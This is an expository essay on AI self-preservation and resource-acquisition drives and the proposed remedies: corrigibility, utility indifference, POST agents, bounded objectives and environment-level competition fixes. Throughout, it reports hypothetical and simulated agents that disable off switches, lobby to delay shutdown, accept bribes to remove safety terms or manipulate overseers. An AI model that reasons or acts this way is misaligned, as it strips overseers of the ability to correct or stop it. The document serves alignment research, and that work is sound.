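# Fixing the agent or fixing the competition: remedies for AI drives toward survival and resources

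## Two explanations of why AI systems might seek survival and resources

An AI system might preserve itself or acquire resources even though nobody asked it to. It preserves itself when it acts to stay in operation, for instance by making itself hard to switch off. It acquires resources when it gathers money, computing power, access or influence beyond what its task clearly needs. AI safety researchers worry about both behaviours because each makes it harder for people to correct a system that turns out to have the wrong goals.

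One explanation of why AI systems might seek survival and resources is that a capable agent works out that it will not reach its goal if somebody switches it off, and will reach it less well with few resources. This *reasoning route* applies to almost any goal. The other explanation is the *selection route*. People and organisations copy, keep and fund some systems more than others, and the systems that survive and gather resources become more common, whether or not any of them reasons about it.

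Which explanation someone accepts affects the remedy they will favor. Someone who accepts the reasoning explanation will want to change the agent's goals, while someone who accepts the selection explanation will want to change the conditions under which systems compete.

### An agent that thinks ahead

In this literature, an *agent* is a system that has a goal and chooses actions by how well it expects them to serve that goal. Verbs such as "want" and "prefer" are shorthand for this pattern of choice and don't imply feelings. A *utility function* assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Because the results of most actions are uncertain, the agent compares actions by their *expected utilities*. To calculate an action's expected utility, it multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adds up the products.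 An *instrumental goal* is something the agent wants because it helps to reach another goal, as a traveller wants a ticket.

Omohundro (2008) introduced "basic AI drives" and gave the explanation based on reasoning its standard form. A drive is a tendency that a sufficiently advanced system will have "unless explicitly counteracted". With this qualification, the thesis is a claim about how such systems behave by default, which leaves room for remedies.

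Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference presentation of the paper, gives the stock example of a robot whose only goal is to play and win chess. An unplugged robot plays no more games, so its utility function gives a very low score to every future in which it is unplugged. If the robot can predict the effects of its actions, it will therefore act to prevent the unplugging. Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) reduces the argument to this step and adds that his nine-year-old nephew understands it easily, though very smart adults still dispute it.

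Omohundro's *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) sorts the drives into four groups: self-protection, resource acquisition, efficiency and self-improvement. Self-protection includes protecting the utility function, since a chess robot reprogrammed to play checkers as well will play less chess. The robot also has a drive to acquire resources, because more computing power improves its search and money buys chess books and tutors. Its utility function doesn't penalize theft or injury, so it has no reason of its own to limit itself to honest means.

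Suppose a system expects 10 units of whatever it values if it keeps running and 0 if somebody shuts it down. It estimates a 50% chance of shutdown. It could disable the off switch and be certain of success, but doing so would use up 1 of those units.

- Leaving the switch alone yields ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5.
- Disabling the switch yields 10 − 1 = 9.

More generally, suppose running is worth *V* to the agent, the chance of shutdown is *p*, and disabling the switch reduces that value by *c*. The agent does better by disabling the switch whenever *pV* is greater than *c*. If *V* is 10 and *c* is 1, this holds for any chance of shutdown above one in ten. The 10 may stand for chess games or for cups of coffee delivered. The agent acts to survive even though the calculation assigns no value to survival itself.

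All this assumes that the agent maximises expected utility. Omohundro defends the assumption with a theorem from economics that an agent that behaves otherwise can be exploited. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, wasting time and fuel without becoming better off by their own standards. A system that can rewrite itself would have reason to remove such flaws. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, adopts expected utility maximisation as the field's standard assumption but is sceptical of the arguments that optimisation must produce it.

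*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) makes the case for resources more formally. It models a universe split into regions, with an agent whose total utility is the sum of its utilities for the final state of each region. The agent's resources determine which actions it can take. Extra resources never rule out an action, so they never lower the value of the best available plan, and they raise it whenever the best plan needs something the agent does not yet have.

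An agent that is completely indifferent to a region, such as the one where humans live, may still have reason to use it. If an action there yields at least as many resources as it consumes, as solar panels eventually generate the energy it took to make them, the agent loses nothing by taking it and may gain the means to do more elsewhere. The agent will leave the region untouched only if its utility function gives it a specific reason to. On the same model, the agent trades with others for as long as trade brings in more than force would.

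The model is simple, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that its division of the world into independent regions is not entirely realistic. They also answer the objection that nobody can predict what a superintelligent machine would do. A weak player facing a very strong chess program cannot predict its next move but can predict with great confidence who will win. They argue that predicting a machine would seek survival and resources is like predicting who will win the game.

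### A population that somebody copies

The selection route begins with many systems instead of one. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, builds it on three conditions that the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin formulated for natural selection, none of which is peculiar to living things:

1. *Variation*: the members of the population differ.
2. *Retention*: later members tend to resemble earlier ones, usually because somebody copied them.
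3. *Differential fitness*: some variants spread faster than others. The *fitness* of a type of system is the rate at which it gets copied or kept, relative to its rivals.

AI systems meet the first condition because companies, armies and private users adapt them to different purposes. Copying files is the most direct way to meet the second, retention, but Hendrycks points out that retention does not require exact copies. A developer who trains a new model from scratch still reuses the architectures, datasets and training environments that worked last time. AI systems meet the third because buyers adopt some products and drop others, and competitors imitate whatever sells.

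To explain why self-preservation would spread under these conditions, Hendrycks imagines two AIs, one easy to deactivate and the other so entangled in an organisation's daily work that deactivating it is a nuisance. Over time people will switch off more of the first kind, leaving the second. Owners also keep agents that have influence and resources, because those agents do their work better. Hendrycks applies similar reasoning to breaking the law. A company that instructs its AI never to break the law competes with one that instructs its AI not to get caught. The second AI may seldom break the law, but it has every option the first has and a few more, so it will generally do better.

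The AI systems in these accounts don't need to intend anything. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite of cattle, makes an ant climb to the top of a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat it. This behaviour evolved without any plan on the fluke's part, because flukes that affected ants this way left more descendants. Hendrycks calls AI systems "selfish" in the same sense, meaning that their behaviour spreads their own information at others' expense.

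Given time, a small difference in fitness is enough for a less scrupulous type of AI system to overtake a helpful one. Suppose the helpful type makes up 99% of a population and its rival the other 1%, and that in each generation a helpful system leaves 95 copies of itself for every 100 that a rival leaves. The ratio of helpful systems to rivals starts at 99 to 1 and is multiplied by 0.95 each generation, so after *n* generations it is 99 × 0.95ⁿ. The two types are equally common when *n* is slightly under 90.

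The helpful share falls slowly at first. It drops by about a twentieth of a percentage point in the first generation and is still near 91% after 45 generations. It reaches 50% after about 90 generations, when it is falling by more than a percentage point per generation, and is down to about 1% after 180. Starting at 99.99% instead of 99% only delays the even split until about generation 180. The share can fall this way without anyone deleting a helpful system, since both types can grow in number the whole time.

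This example assumes that the handicap is 5% and that it persists for ninety generations without anyone intervening. The timescale depends on what counts as a generation. Ninety generations would take ninety years if each is a yearly release of a new model, but only about three months if each is a daily round of copying and pruning among deployed agents. Hendrycks expects generations to become very short, and imagines several passing within minutes once AI systems develop their own successors.

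He also makes a stronger claim, that natural selection among AIs is assured once the three conditions hold, and only its intensity is uncertain. This claim is reasonable, but it doesn't show that selection will produce self-preserving machines. The same conditions hold in dog kennels, which produce obedient dogs. His argument therefore depends mostly on a further premise about which traits get a system copied.

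### What has to be true for each

The reasoning route requires a lot of the agent and very little of its surroundings. The agent must have a goal about the future that it can still fail to achieve after being shut down. It also needs enough foresight to connect shutdown with that failure, and a way to resist that would set back the goal less than it expects shutdown to. If these conditions hold, a single agent is enough, and it may act at its first opportunity, with no earlier similar behaviour to warn people.

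In the selection explanation, the agent can be quite unsophisticated. The entangled system in Hendrycks's example need not represent its off switch, or even itself. The explanation requires a population whose members differ, a process that copies some of them more than others, and many rounds of copying. Without the copying, or after only two or three rounds, a 5% advantage has no visible effect.

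The two processes can also reinforce each other. Omohundro says that economic competition and biological evolution push agents towards rational behaviour because rivals exploit their irrationality. He adds that this pressure acts only on weaknesses that a competitor is currently exploiting, whereas a self-improving AI would look for every weakness it might have. In Hendrycks's scenario, reasoning comes first. Some AIs protect themselves because they cannot otherwise reach their goals, and competition then multiplies them.

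The two explanations predict somewhat different AIs. Hendrycks contrasts "fitness convergence" with the older idea of instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different final goals will adopt the same instrumental ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a paperclip maximiser, an AI that turns all the matter it can reach into paperclips. Instrumental convergence allows such an AI to take over the world despite its obsession. Hendrycks argues that it would not be very fit in a population of rivals without the obsession, because grabbing power without limit has drawbacks. Selection favours whatever gets a system copied, which may be much less extreme than seeking unlimited power.

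### How much does the reasoning route predict?

In a Human Progress article about HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that kills its crew to avoid disconnection, the philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks that people who expect AI systems to seek survival are projecting. Until recently, the only goal-directed agents people knew were products of evolution, which must stay alive to achieve anything else, so people expect the same of machines. But no chess engine resists a reboot just before it delivers mate, because its goal is confined to one game, or even one move. Boudry wants designers to keep goals limited in this way, so that they apply only while the system is running and are always subject to further instructions. He suggests that designers could perhaps also set the reward to zero for any resistance to shutdown.

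Chess engines are a good counterexample to the claim that intelligence alone brings a wish to survive. They do not refute the conditional claim, because a chess engine has no goal that extends beyond the game and no model of being unplugged. Boudry's proposed clause does not refute it either, because Omohundro allowed for explicit counteraction of this kind. Adding the clause to the arithmetic above makes disabling the switch yield 0 instead of 9, so the agent leaves the switch alone.

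How well such a clause would hold remains in dispute. Omohundro expects a capable system to look for ways around a barrier against modifying itself, perhaps by building a proxy to do what it may not do itself. He does not demonstrate this, and Boudry does not show that the clause would always hold. The two sides disagree less about selection than they appear to. Boudry concedes that a Darwinian contest without human supervision would produce machines that resist being switched off, and denies only that present AI development is such a contest, since humans act as its breeders.

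Tarsney is sympathetic but raises a more damaging worry. He grants that power, in which he includes survival and resources, is useful for most goals, and then examines how much anyone can predict from that. He measures an agent's power by the range of *lotteries* it can bring about, where a lottery is a set of probabilities over final outcomes. To represent ignorance of an agent's goals, he draws its utility function at random, with no outcome favoured in advance.

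Some results support the explanation based on reasoning. If one position offers every lottery that another offers, plus others, a random agent is more likely to choose it. If it extends the range of lotteries in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it and will take at least a small risk to reach it. Survival fits this pattern well, because destruction leaves an agent with only the lottery over what happens without it, and a surviving agent could usually get that same lottery by doing nothing.

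Real choices, though, usually add some options and remove others. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and two positions. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome and face equal chances of the other three. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to ½, with ⅙ for each of the rest. An agent that is content with everything except one disaster gets an expected utility of 1 from the first position and ⅚ from the second. An agent that cares about only one outcome gets ⅓ from the first and ½ from the second. Which position gives more power therefore depends on the agent's goals, which the observer does not know. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can both rank every pair of positions and predict which of the two an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose.

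His own reply is that the gap closes as the stakes rise. Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, is at least as good as any other position for every utility function, and nearly absolute power is nearly as good. The thesis therefore predicts a lot about a system with a real chance of dominating everyone else, but fairly little about one with many rivals, where seeking power is risky and rules out other things worth having.

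The case for survival is therefore stronger than the case for resources, where Tarsney himself calls the connection more tenuous. Nearly any agent that meets the three requirements can be expected to resist when doing so requires almost no sacrifice. Whether it would make a larger sacrifice depends on *p*, *V* and *c*, and therefore on its goals. Developers also do not choose goals at random, and Tarsney does not claim that the goals of actual systems will resemble a random draw.

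### Two families of fixes

Each explanation suggests a different kind of remedy. An *agent-level fix* changes what a single system wants or how it chooses. Designers might make an agent accept correction and shutdown, limit its objectives so that it gains little from more power, or give it good values and hope they hold up under competition. An *environment-level fix* changes which systems get built, copied, funded or kept. Options include a single authority above all the competitors, agreements to slow a race, human control over replication, and rewards that make helpful systems the ones that spread.

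A hard test of any of these remedies is to assume that the other route is at work. If a developer completely fixes the agent in the first example, it gains nothing by disabling its switch. Operators will then find it easy to turn off, and may turn it off slightly more often than rivals that resist shutdown more. If it loses 5% of its copies per generation as a result, the second example applies, and after ninety generations only half the population has the fix. If a government instead ends all competition and permits only one system to run, the agent in the first example has the same incentive as before, because that example involved only one system. Disabling the switch still yields 9, and leaving it alone still yields 5.

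Although Hendrycks is the main advocate of the selection route, his remedies cover both the agent and its environment. He sorts them into objectives, internal safety and institutions, and the first two are agent-level fixes in the sense above. Under objectives he discusses a simulated "moral parliament", in which each ethical theory gets delegates in proportion to how likely people think it is to be true, and the AI follows the outcome of their bargaining. Under internal safety he discusses an artificial conscience, a separate module that removes unacceptable actions from the agent's list of candidates, and tools for inspecting the inside of a network. Institutions include regulation modelled on aviation and a coalition of AIs and humans strong enough to restrain any defector.

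Selection can act only on differences that somebody can detect, so a behavioural test can favour systems that behave well only while being tested, as Volkswagen's emissions software did. Inspecting systems' internals would give people better grounds for choosing which ones to eliminate. But Hendrycks does not think fixing individual agents is enough. Evolutionary pressure may lead to systems that get around any internal constraint, and where some developers build altruistic AIs, others will build less altruistic ones that outcompete them.

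Omohundro traces these drives to the agent's reasoning, but he also proposes a remedy outside the agent. He wants cooperative goals built into the systems, along with laws and enforcement like those that keep human sociopaths from doing harm. Such laws could work by changing the agent's calculation. If enforcement raises the agent's loss from disabling the switch from 1 to 6, disabling it yields 4, which is less than the agent gets by leaving it alone.

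## Corrigibility and utility indifference

Designers could change how much the agent loses if somebody shuts it down, instead of increasing how much it loses by disabling the off switch, as Omohundro's laws would. Let *k* be the value the agent places on shutdown, which was 0 in the switch example. Disabling the switch then benefits the agent only if *p*(*V* − *k*) is greater than *c*, where *V* is still the value of running, *p* the chance of shutdown and *c* the loss from disabling the switch. If *k* equals *V*, then *p*(*V* − *k*) is zero and the agent gains nothing by resisting.

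This adjustment, called *utility indifference*, is one attempt to make an agent *corrigible*. A corrigible agent does not resist when authorised people try to correct it or shut it down, and it helps them where needed.

### What a corrigible agent must do

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) sets four conditions for a corrigible agent. The agent must tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive them. It must tend to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break, or at least report the fault. It must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it rewrites itself or builds other agents.

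They then narrow the problem to a single shutdown button, because shutdown is a crude form of correction and fairly easy to formalise. They assume two utility functions. *N* covers normal operation and is the programmers' first, possibly mistaken, attempt to write down what they want. *S* rewards shutting down. The task is to combine *N* and *S* into one utility function that meets five requirements:

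1. The agent shuts down if somebody presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or get someone else to.
4. It builds subagents (systems that do part of its work) and successors only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise it maximises *N*.

One of the two shortcuts that Soares and colleagues reject is to make the agent uncertain about its goals, so that it learns them from people. Suppose the programmers tell it to maximise everyone's inner satisfaction, whatever that turns out to involve. The agent may investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, and it will still resist anyone who tries to stop it drugging people, because the mistake is in the rule it uses to learn its goals.

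The other shortcut is to penalise bad behaviour. Boudry, for example, suggests a reward of zero for resisting shutdown. But an agent that could still gain from misleading its programmers will look for ways to do it that the penalty doesn't cover. Soares and colleagues compare this approach to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element, and they want an agent that never has an incentive to mislead in the first place.

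The requirement that the agent not cause a press matters when *k* is too high. Suppose cautious designers set it to 14. Leaving the switch alone is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 14 = 12. If the agent can trigger the switch and loses only 1 unit of utility by doing so, triggering it is worth 14 − 1 = 13, so the agent will shut itself down instead of working. An agent that cannot reach the switch might deliberately do harm to make people press it.

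With even odds of shutdown, the agent leaves the switch alone as long as *k* lies between *V* − 2*c* and *V* + 2*c*, here between 8 and 12. The range narrows as *c* shrinks. A very capable agent can interfere with almost no effort, so *c* is close to zero and *k* has to equal *V* almost exactly.

*The Law of Stop* (2026) describes a recent design that deliberately breaks the third requirement, Vincent Conitzer's "shutdown safety valves". The design gives a system shutdown as its main goal and useful work as a secondary one. A weak system cannot escape its containment to reach the main goal, so it does the work. A system strong enough to escape shuts itself down. The design works only if shutting itself down is easier for a strong system than provoking people into shutting it down.

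### The compensating term

A fixed *k* soon becomes outdated. If the agent's prospects improve and *V* rises to 20 while *k* stays at 10, the agent again has an incentive to disable the switch. The compensation therefore has to change with the agent's own expectations.

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, worked out how to do this. He imagines someone with a finger on a detonator, ready to blow up an AI at the first sign of defection. A very intelligent AI would take control of the detonator before defecting. But if it valued being blown up exactly as much as defecting successfully, taking the detonator would only complicate its plan, and it would probably not bother. The designers could then still stop it without understanding its goals.

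For worlds in which the explosion or shutdown happens, Armstrong replaces the agent's utility function with

*v*(*ω*) = *u*(*ω*) − *U*(*E*₁) + *U*(*E*₀)

The symbols have these meanings:

- *ω* is one possible world, in the sense of a complete history.
- *u* is the original utility function and *v* the adjusted one. In worlds without a shutdown, *v* and *u* are the same.
- *E* is a set of worlds that share one history up to the moment when the shutdown either happens or doesn't. *E*₁ contains the worlds in *E* where it happens, and *E*₀ those where it does not.
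- *U*(*E*₁) is the average of *u* over the worlds in *E*₁, weighted by their probability. *U*(*E*₀) is the same average for *E*₀.

Subtracting *U*(*E*₁) removes the utility the agent expected from shutdown, and adding *U*(*E*₀) gives it the utility it expected from carrying on. In the switch example, *U*(*E*₁) is 0 and *U*(*E*₀) is 10, so a world with a shutdown now scores 0 − 0 + 10 = 10.

- Leaving the switch alone yields ½ × 10 + ½ × 10 = 10.
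- Disabling the switch yields 10 − 1 = 9.

The agent leaves the switch alone, and would do so at any probability of shutdown.

Armstrong requires the event that triggers the shutdown to be something like a quantum measurement, whose result the agent cannot learn early. If the agent becomes certain in advance that the shutdown will happen, *E*₀ contains only impossible worlds, and computing its average means dividing zero by zero. A person's decision to press a button is much easier to foresee than the result of a quantum measurement.

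Soares and colleagues adapt the method to such a button. In their model the agent takes an action *a*, the programmers press the button or leave it, and the agent then acts again. Without a press it scores the outcome by *N*. After a press it scores the outcome by *S* plus a correction:

*f*(*a*) = E[*N* | no press, *a*] − E[*S* | press, *a*]

Here E[X | Y] is the expected value of X given Y. The correction does not depend on the agent's second action, so it cannot affect which second action is best, and after a press the agent shuts down as *S* requires. The correction does affect the choice of first action, because it makes the expected value of any first action *a* equal to E[*N* | no press, *a*], however likely a press is. Until somebody presses the button, the agent therefore behaves exactly as if it were certain that nobody will.

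### How indifferent agents fail

An agent that acts as if nobody will ever press the shutdown button has no reason to keep it working. Suppose the button breaks, and repairing it would reduce the agent's expected utility from 10 to 9.99. The agent would leave it broken.

The same reasoning applies to whatever the agent builds. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that starts a construction project and writes the software for the heavy machinery. It could write software that safely stops the machines when somebody presses the button, but it won't if that takes even slightly more time or computing power. Machinery that keeps running after a press may score terribly on *S*, but the correction cancels the entire loss. They prove that the agent will give up any amount of its ability to shut down for any gain in *N*, however small. It therefore has no reason to pass that ability on to a successor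 if doing so lowers *N* at all.

The agent also makes strange bets. Suppose it gets a utility of 10 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. It can watch the toss, which has an expected utility of 5, or first build an arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails. If it builds the arm, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the average utility without a press is 10. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though the arm can't affect the coin. It would also remove a device that pressed the button after heads. If it expected its programmers to shut it down after what it regards as very good news, it would have an incentive to change them so that they wouldn't.

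Soares and colleagues think the betting problem might be fixed by having the agent consider what would have happened if nobody had pressed the button, instead of what is true in the worlds where nobody presses it. They are less hopeful about the successor problem, because indifference depends on compensating the agent with utility when the button is pressed. They say the version in Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015) avoids the successor problem but still leads the agent to take bad gambles.

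### Holtman's repair

Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, attributes part of the successor problem to how Soares and colleagues model the agent. They place the utility function outside the simulated world, where nothing can alter it, so their agent has no reason to protect it. Holtman places it inside the world, and his agent judges the future by its present reward function. Because a successor with a materially different function would do worse by that standard, the agent has a reason to protect the function, including the part that governs its behaviour after the button is pressed.

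Holtman's running example is an agent in charge of a car factory. In each period it can build ten cars, earning 2 points for each petrol car and 1 for each electric one. After six periods the public decides that petrol cars were a mistake and presses a button, and from then on each new petrol car loses the agent 2 points. The agent can give up one car in any period to lobby for an earlier or later press. In Holtman's simulations, the uncorrected agent lobbied for delay whenever it had any power to do so, and with enough power it delayed the press for all 25 periods of the factory's lifetime. The corrected agent did not lobby at any of the five levels of power he shows.

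Holtman's correction compares two agents at the moment of the press, both starting in the real agent's exact situation, one with the old goals and one with the new. The real agent receives the difference between what the two could expect to earn. This also removes the incentive to bet on the coin. After tails, an agent with the old goals could earn nothing, so the compensation is zero and the arm is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5, no better than watching.

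The correction alone does not ensure that the agent preserves equipment or builds subagents that can be stopped. In one simulation, the agent would not give up a single car to save the electric production line it would need after the press. Holtman therefore adds a penalty of 10,000 that applies whenever an agent with the post-press goals could no longer reach a minimum score. With the penalty, the agent protects the electric line and stops building petrol-car lines that nobody can switch off. The penalty still does not prevent a subagent that makes only petrol engines, because the reward function counts finished cars. For such cases, Holtman relies on his expectation that advanced agents will want subagents they can redirect, and on the possibility that society could make components with a stop function the cheapest.

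His proof assumes that the agent always has a best action available that leaves its reward function unchanged, and that neither the reward calculations nor the physics of the surrounding world depend on which reward function the agent holds. He thinks engineers could come close enough to meeting the physics assumption in practice. The design also needs a button that takes real resources to press or disable, because otherwise the agent is indifferent between pressing it and disabling it.

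The first assumption is the easiest to break. Holtman invents a "Bribal Cat" that offers the agent free petrol cars for deleting its correction term. The agent refuses four cars but accepts six, then resumes lobbying. A penalty of 10,000 for changing its reward function raises the bribe needed to about 5,000 cars, since each car is worth 2. With much larger penalties, the agent starts building elaborate defences against giant meteorites and becomes easy to blackmail. Holtman concludes that no design is corrigible in every possible world.

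### Impossibility results and their limits

In 2024, the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a theorem that narrows the options for rewarding an agent in a way that avoids these trade-offs. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) restates it. The theorem assumes that an agent has consistent preferences, plans ahead by working backwards from later choices, and cares only about what follows from tampering with its button, not about the tampering itself. Such an agent will reliably act to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects without one, and will act to cause a press if it prefers what it expects after one. It will therefore leave the button alone only if it has neither preference.

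*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves a related result for agents that maximise expected reward in a world they observe only in part. Its solution splits the reward into separate scores and ranks them. The agent uses its task score only to choose among actions that the higher-ranked safety scores allow, so no amount of task reward can outweigh a safety score the way the Cat's cars did. This removes the trade-off, but it does not tell the agent when to stop being careful. Soares and colleagues had already warned that an agent told to preserve its shutdown behaviour no matter what might use valuable resources to check repeatedly that it could still shut down.

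Thorstad doubts that the theorem applies to the cases people fear, though he does not dispute the theorem itself. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. He argues that an agent urgently asked to stop also learns something new, since the request is evidence that continuing could be disastrous. If the agent cares at all about what people want, it will also mind having disobeyed them, contrary to Thornley's assumption about tampering. This objection works for an agent that treats the request as evidence about what it should do. But the same request would not sway the agent that drugs people, because the fault lies in its rule for learning what people want. How reassuring Thorstad's argument is therefore depends on how often training produces faults of that kind, which we cannot determine from the theorem.

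### Agents with no preference about how long they run

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to have *Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories* (POST), an approach his theorem leaves open. A *trajectory* is the whole course of events from an agent's start to its shutdown. A POST agent prefers ten coins to nine if both trajectories are the same length, but has no preference between trajectories of different lengths.

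Lacking a preference is different from being indifferent. If an agent is indifferent between shutdown and running because it values both at 10, raising the value of running to 10.01 makes it prefer to run. A POST agent has no preference between a short trajectory with no coins and a long one with 10, and it still has none if the long one has 11, so nobody needs to calculate a compensation and keep it up to date.

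In the switch example, the agent can compare its two options only over the long trajectory, where leaving the switch alone yields 10 and disabling it yields 9, so it has no reason to spend resources disabling it. Thornley proves that POST, with some further conditions, implies a property he calls Neutrality+, under which the agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each trajectory length is. Such an agent could still build another agent that lacks this property, but it would not spend resources to hide this, so people would be more likely to notice.

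In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) train agents with a reward that shrinks when an agent repeatedly chooses trajectories of the same length. The agent does best by varying the length at random and collecting as much as it can within the length it chooses. They test this on small grids where an agent collects coins and can step on a button that changes when its run ends.

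The researchers score the result on two measures. *Neutrality* is the entropy of the lengths the agent chooses, −Σ Pr(*l*) log₂ Pr(*l*), where Pr(*l*) is the probability of a trajectory of length *l*. With two possible lengths, it is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time and 0 if it always chooses the same one. To calculate *usefulness*, they divide the coins the agent collects at each length by the most it could have expected to collect at that length, then average these ratios, weighting each by how often that length occurs.

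Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the method to larger neural networks and to language models. On test grids, the agents scored 11% or 18% higher on usefulness than agents with an ordinary reward, depending on the training algorithm. The team also fine-tuned two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and tested them on a kind of choice missing from their training, in which they could pay to influence when shutdown occurred. For Qwen, the average probability of paying fell from 0.62 to 0.30, and the share of prompts on which paying was the most likely answer fell from 0.59 to 0.01. For Llama, these figures fell from 0.42 to 0.23 and from 0.53 to zero.

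These are large reductions, but an agent that fully met the theory would never give anything up to influence shutdown. A version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* that covers four language models reports smaller reductions. The trained models gave answers that influenced shutdown 5 to 20 percentage points less often than models trained on a conventional reward, and 17 to 27 points less often when there was little to gain by influencing it. This is early evidence that the training generalises somewhat beyond its examples, but it comes from small models with little at stake, so it is weak evidence about an agent that could plan an escape.

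Thorstad's main objection is that neutral agents perform worse. If a button lengthens the run and gives access to more coins, an ordinary agent presses it, while a neutral agent does so only some of the time. Suppose the short run yields 1 coin and the long run yields 2. An agent that chooses evenly between them averages 1.5. If the long run yields 100, it averages 50.5, about half of what the ordinary agent gets. Both agents can have a perfect usefulness score, since the measure compares each run only with others of equal length. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge the gap. The loss disappears if operators alone decide how long a system runs, but it matters for a warehouse robot that must skip a delivery to recharge its battery and run longer.

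### Corrigibility as the only goal

Soares and colleagues noticed a tension between two of their requirements. The agent should build only successors that obey shutdown commands, and otherwise maximise *N*, but nothing specifies how much of *N* it should give up to ensure its successors obey. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would resolve this by dropping *N*. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in October 2025, he proposes training an AI only to be corrigible, with no moral values or aims for the world. It would do useful work because its operators asked it to.

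Harms thinks corrigibility is fragile when it is a constraint on some other goal. An AI that wants to cure cancer has a reason to avoid shutdown, and the constraint must override that reason every time. This conflict does not arise if the AI's only goal is to help its operators stay in control. Unlike utility indifference, this goal would also give an AI that understood it a reason to want successors with the same goal and to report a broken switch, since both help keep people in control.

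No one knows whether training can produce such a goal. When Harms gave the interview, he knew of no benchmarks, training runs or papers that had tested the idea. He calls his own plan extremely dangerous and would prefer that companies slow down. An AI without values of its own would serve bad operators as readily as good ones. By his account, nearly every current training run also rewards models for persisting and acquiring resources. If he is right, the process meant to instil corrigibility as the only goal already favours other goals.

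### Corrigible agents under competition

Harms's remark about training rewards introduces the selection route. All these designs remove a motive from an agent, but none of them stops developers from preferring a less interruptible system or people from copying a variant without the property. Armstrong saw a version of this problem in 2010. He expected that an indifferent AI would stay indifferent when it rewrote itself, unless something made indifference a disadvantage, such as another agent threatening to blow up indifferent AIs. A market that rewards uninterrupted operation would also make indifference a disadvantage.

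The designs have disadvantages that a competitor could exploit. Holtman's agent ignores the coming button press when it invests. In one simulation it stopped production to improve its petrol-car line just before the public banned petrol cars, and never used the improvement. Thornley's agents give up gains they could make by running longer. Soares and colleagues' agent loses nothing by being indifferent before a press, but for the same reason it will give up nothing to preserve that indifference in its successors.

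Such losses can spread through a population that starts out entirely corrigible. Suppose one copy in a thousand loses corrigibility in each generation, because somebody fine-tunes it away or a successor never receives it. If the faulty copies have no advantage, about 93% of the population is still corrigible after 77 generations. If corrigible systems leave only 95 copies for every 100 that the others leave, about half is.

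Corrigibility protects poorly against competitive pressure because a corrigible agent defers to authorised people, who usually include its developer. A company that finds its agents too easy to interrupt can train the next generation to be less interruptible, and a corrigible agent that works as intended will not oppose the change.

Removing an agent's motive to survive also does little against systems like Hendrycks's entangled AI, which needs no such motive. An indifferent agent would not entangle itself in an organisation's work in order to survive. But because it plans as if nobody will ever press the shutdown button, it will take on any role that helps its work even slightly, and will sacrifice nothing to remain easy to remove. Indifference also does nothing to stop operators from keeping the agents that are hardest to replace.

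How much this matters depends on the number of *lineages*, the families of AI systems that pass on weights, training recipes or instructions from one generation to the next. Small differences have time to accumulate when competing developers maintain many lineages and nobody checks which ones remain corrigible. If a single developer makes exact copies of one tested system, selection has no variation to act on. The main worry is then whether the original agent works as intended, which falls under the reasoning route. A developer that releases a few new models and tests each one for corrigibility is closer to the case of exact copies, provided the tests work.

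Customers may also want corrigible systems. Holtman expects owners to welcome a stop button because it limits the damage an agent can do, and so reduces their liability and reputational risk. Regulators could also favor corrigible systems by requiring a working stop mechanism as a condition of sale. If buyers or regulators reverse the 5% handicap in the example above, so that non-corrigible systems leave 95 copies for every 100 corrigible ones, the non-corrigible share settles at about 2% instead of growing until it dominates.

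But owners want a system that defers to them. Holtman points out that an agent's owner may profit greatly when it exploits a loophole, while the rest of society objects, and that owners may not want emergency services to be able to press the stop button without asking. Competition for customers can therefore favour agents that stop only when their owner tells them to. Whether outsiders can also stop them depends on whom the law authorises to press the button.

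## Bounded objectives

Even an agent that always stops on command can do damage before anyone gives the command. Designers could reduce this danger by giving the agent a *bounded objective*, a goal limited in amount, time, side effects or search effort. Further resources then add little or nothing, so the agent has less to gain from power. One example is Boudry's chess engine, whose goal ends with the game.

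### A target amount

The simplest way to bound an objective is to set a finite target, such as making at least ten paperclips. Suppose an agent's utility is 1 if it meets this target and 0 otherwise. Its expected utility is then its probability of success. If it is 99% sure of succeeding, a spare machine might make it 99.9% sure, and a second count of the finished paperclips might add a little more. It never reaches certainty, so it can always find some use for more resources, even though the target is small.

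A target does not remove the incentive to disable the off switch either. If the agent in the earlier switch example has a target of 5 units, it has a 50% chance of meeting the target if it leaves the switch alone, and disabling the switch guarantees success.

A target, such as making ten paperclips, does remove the incentive to gamble. An agent without a target might accept a 50% risk of failure for a chance at a thousand times as many paperclips. For an agent that needs only ten and is already 99% sure of making them, any plan with more than a 1% chance of failing is worse. A target therefore discourages risky attempts to gain power but not safe ones, and a very capable agent will have more safe ones to choose from.

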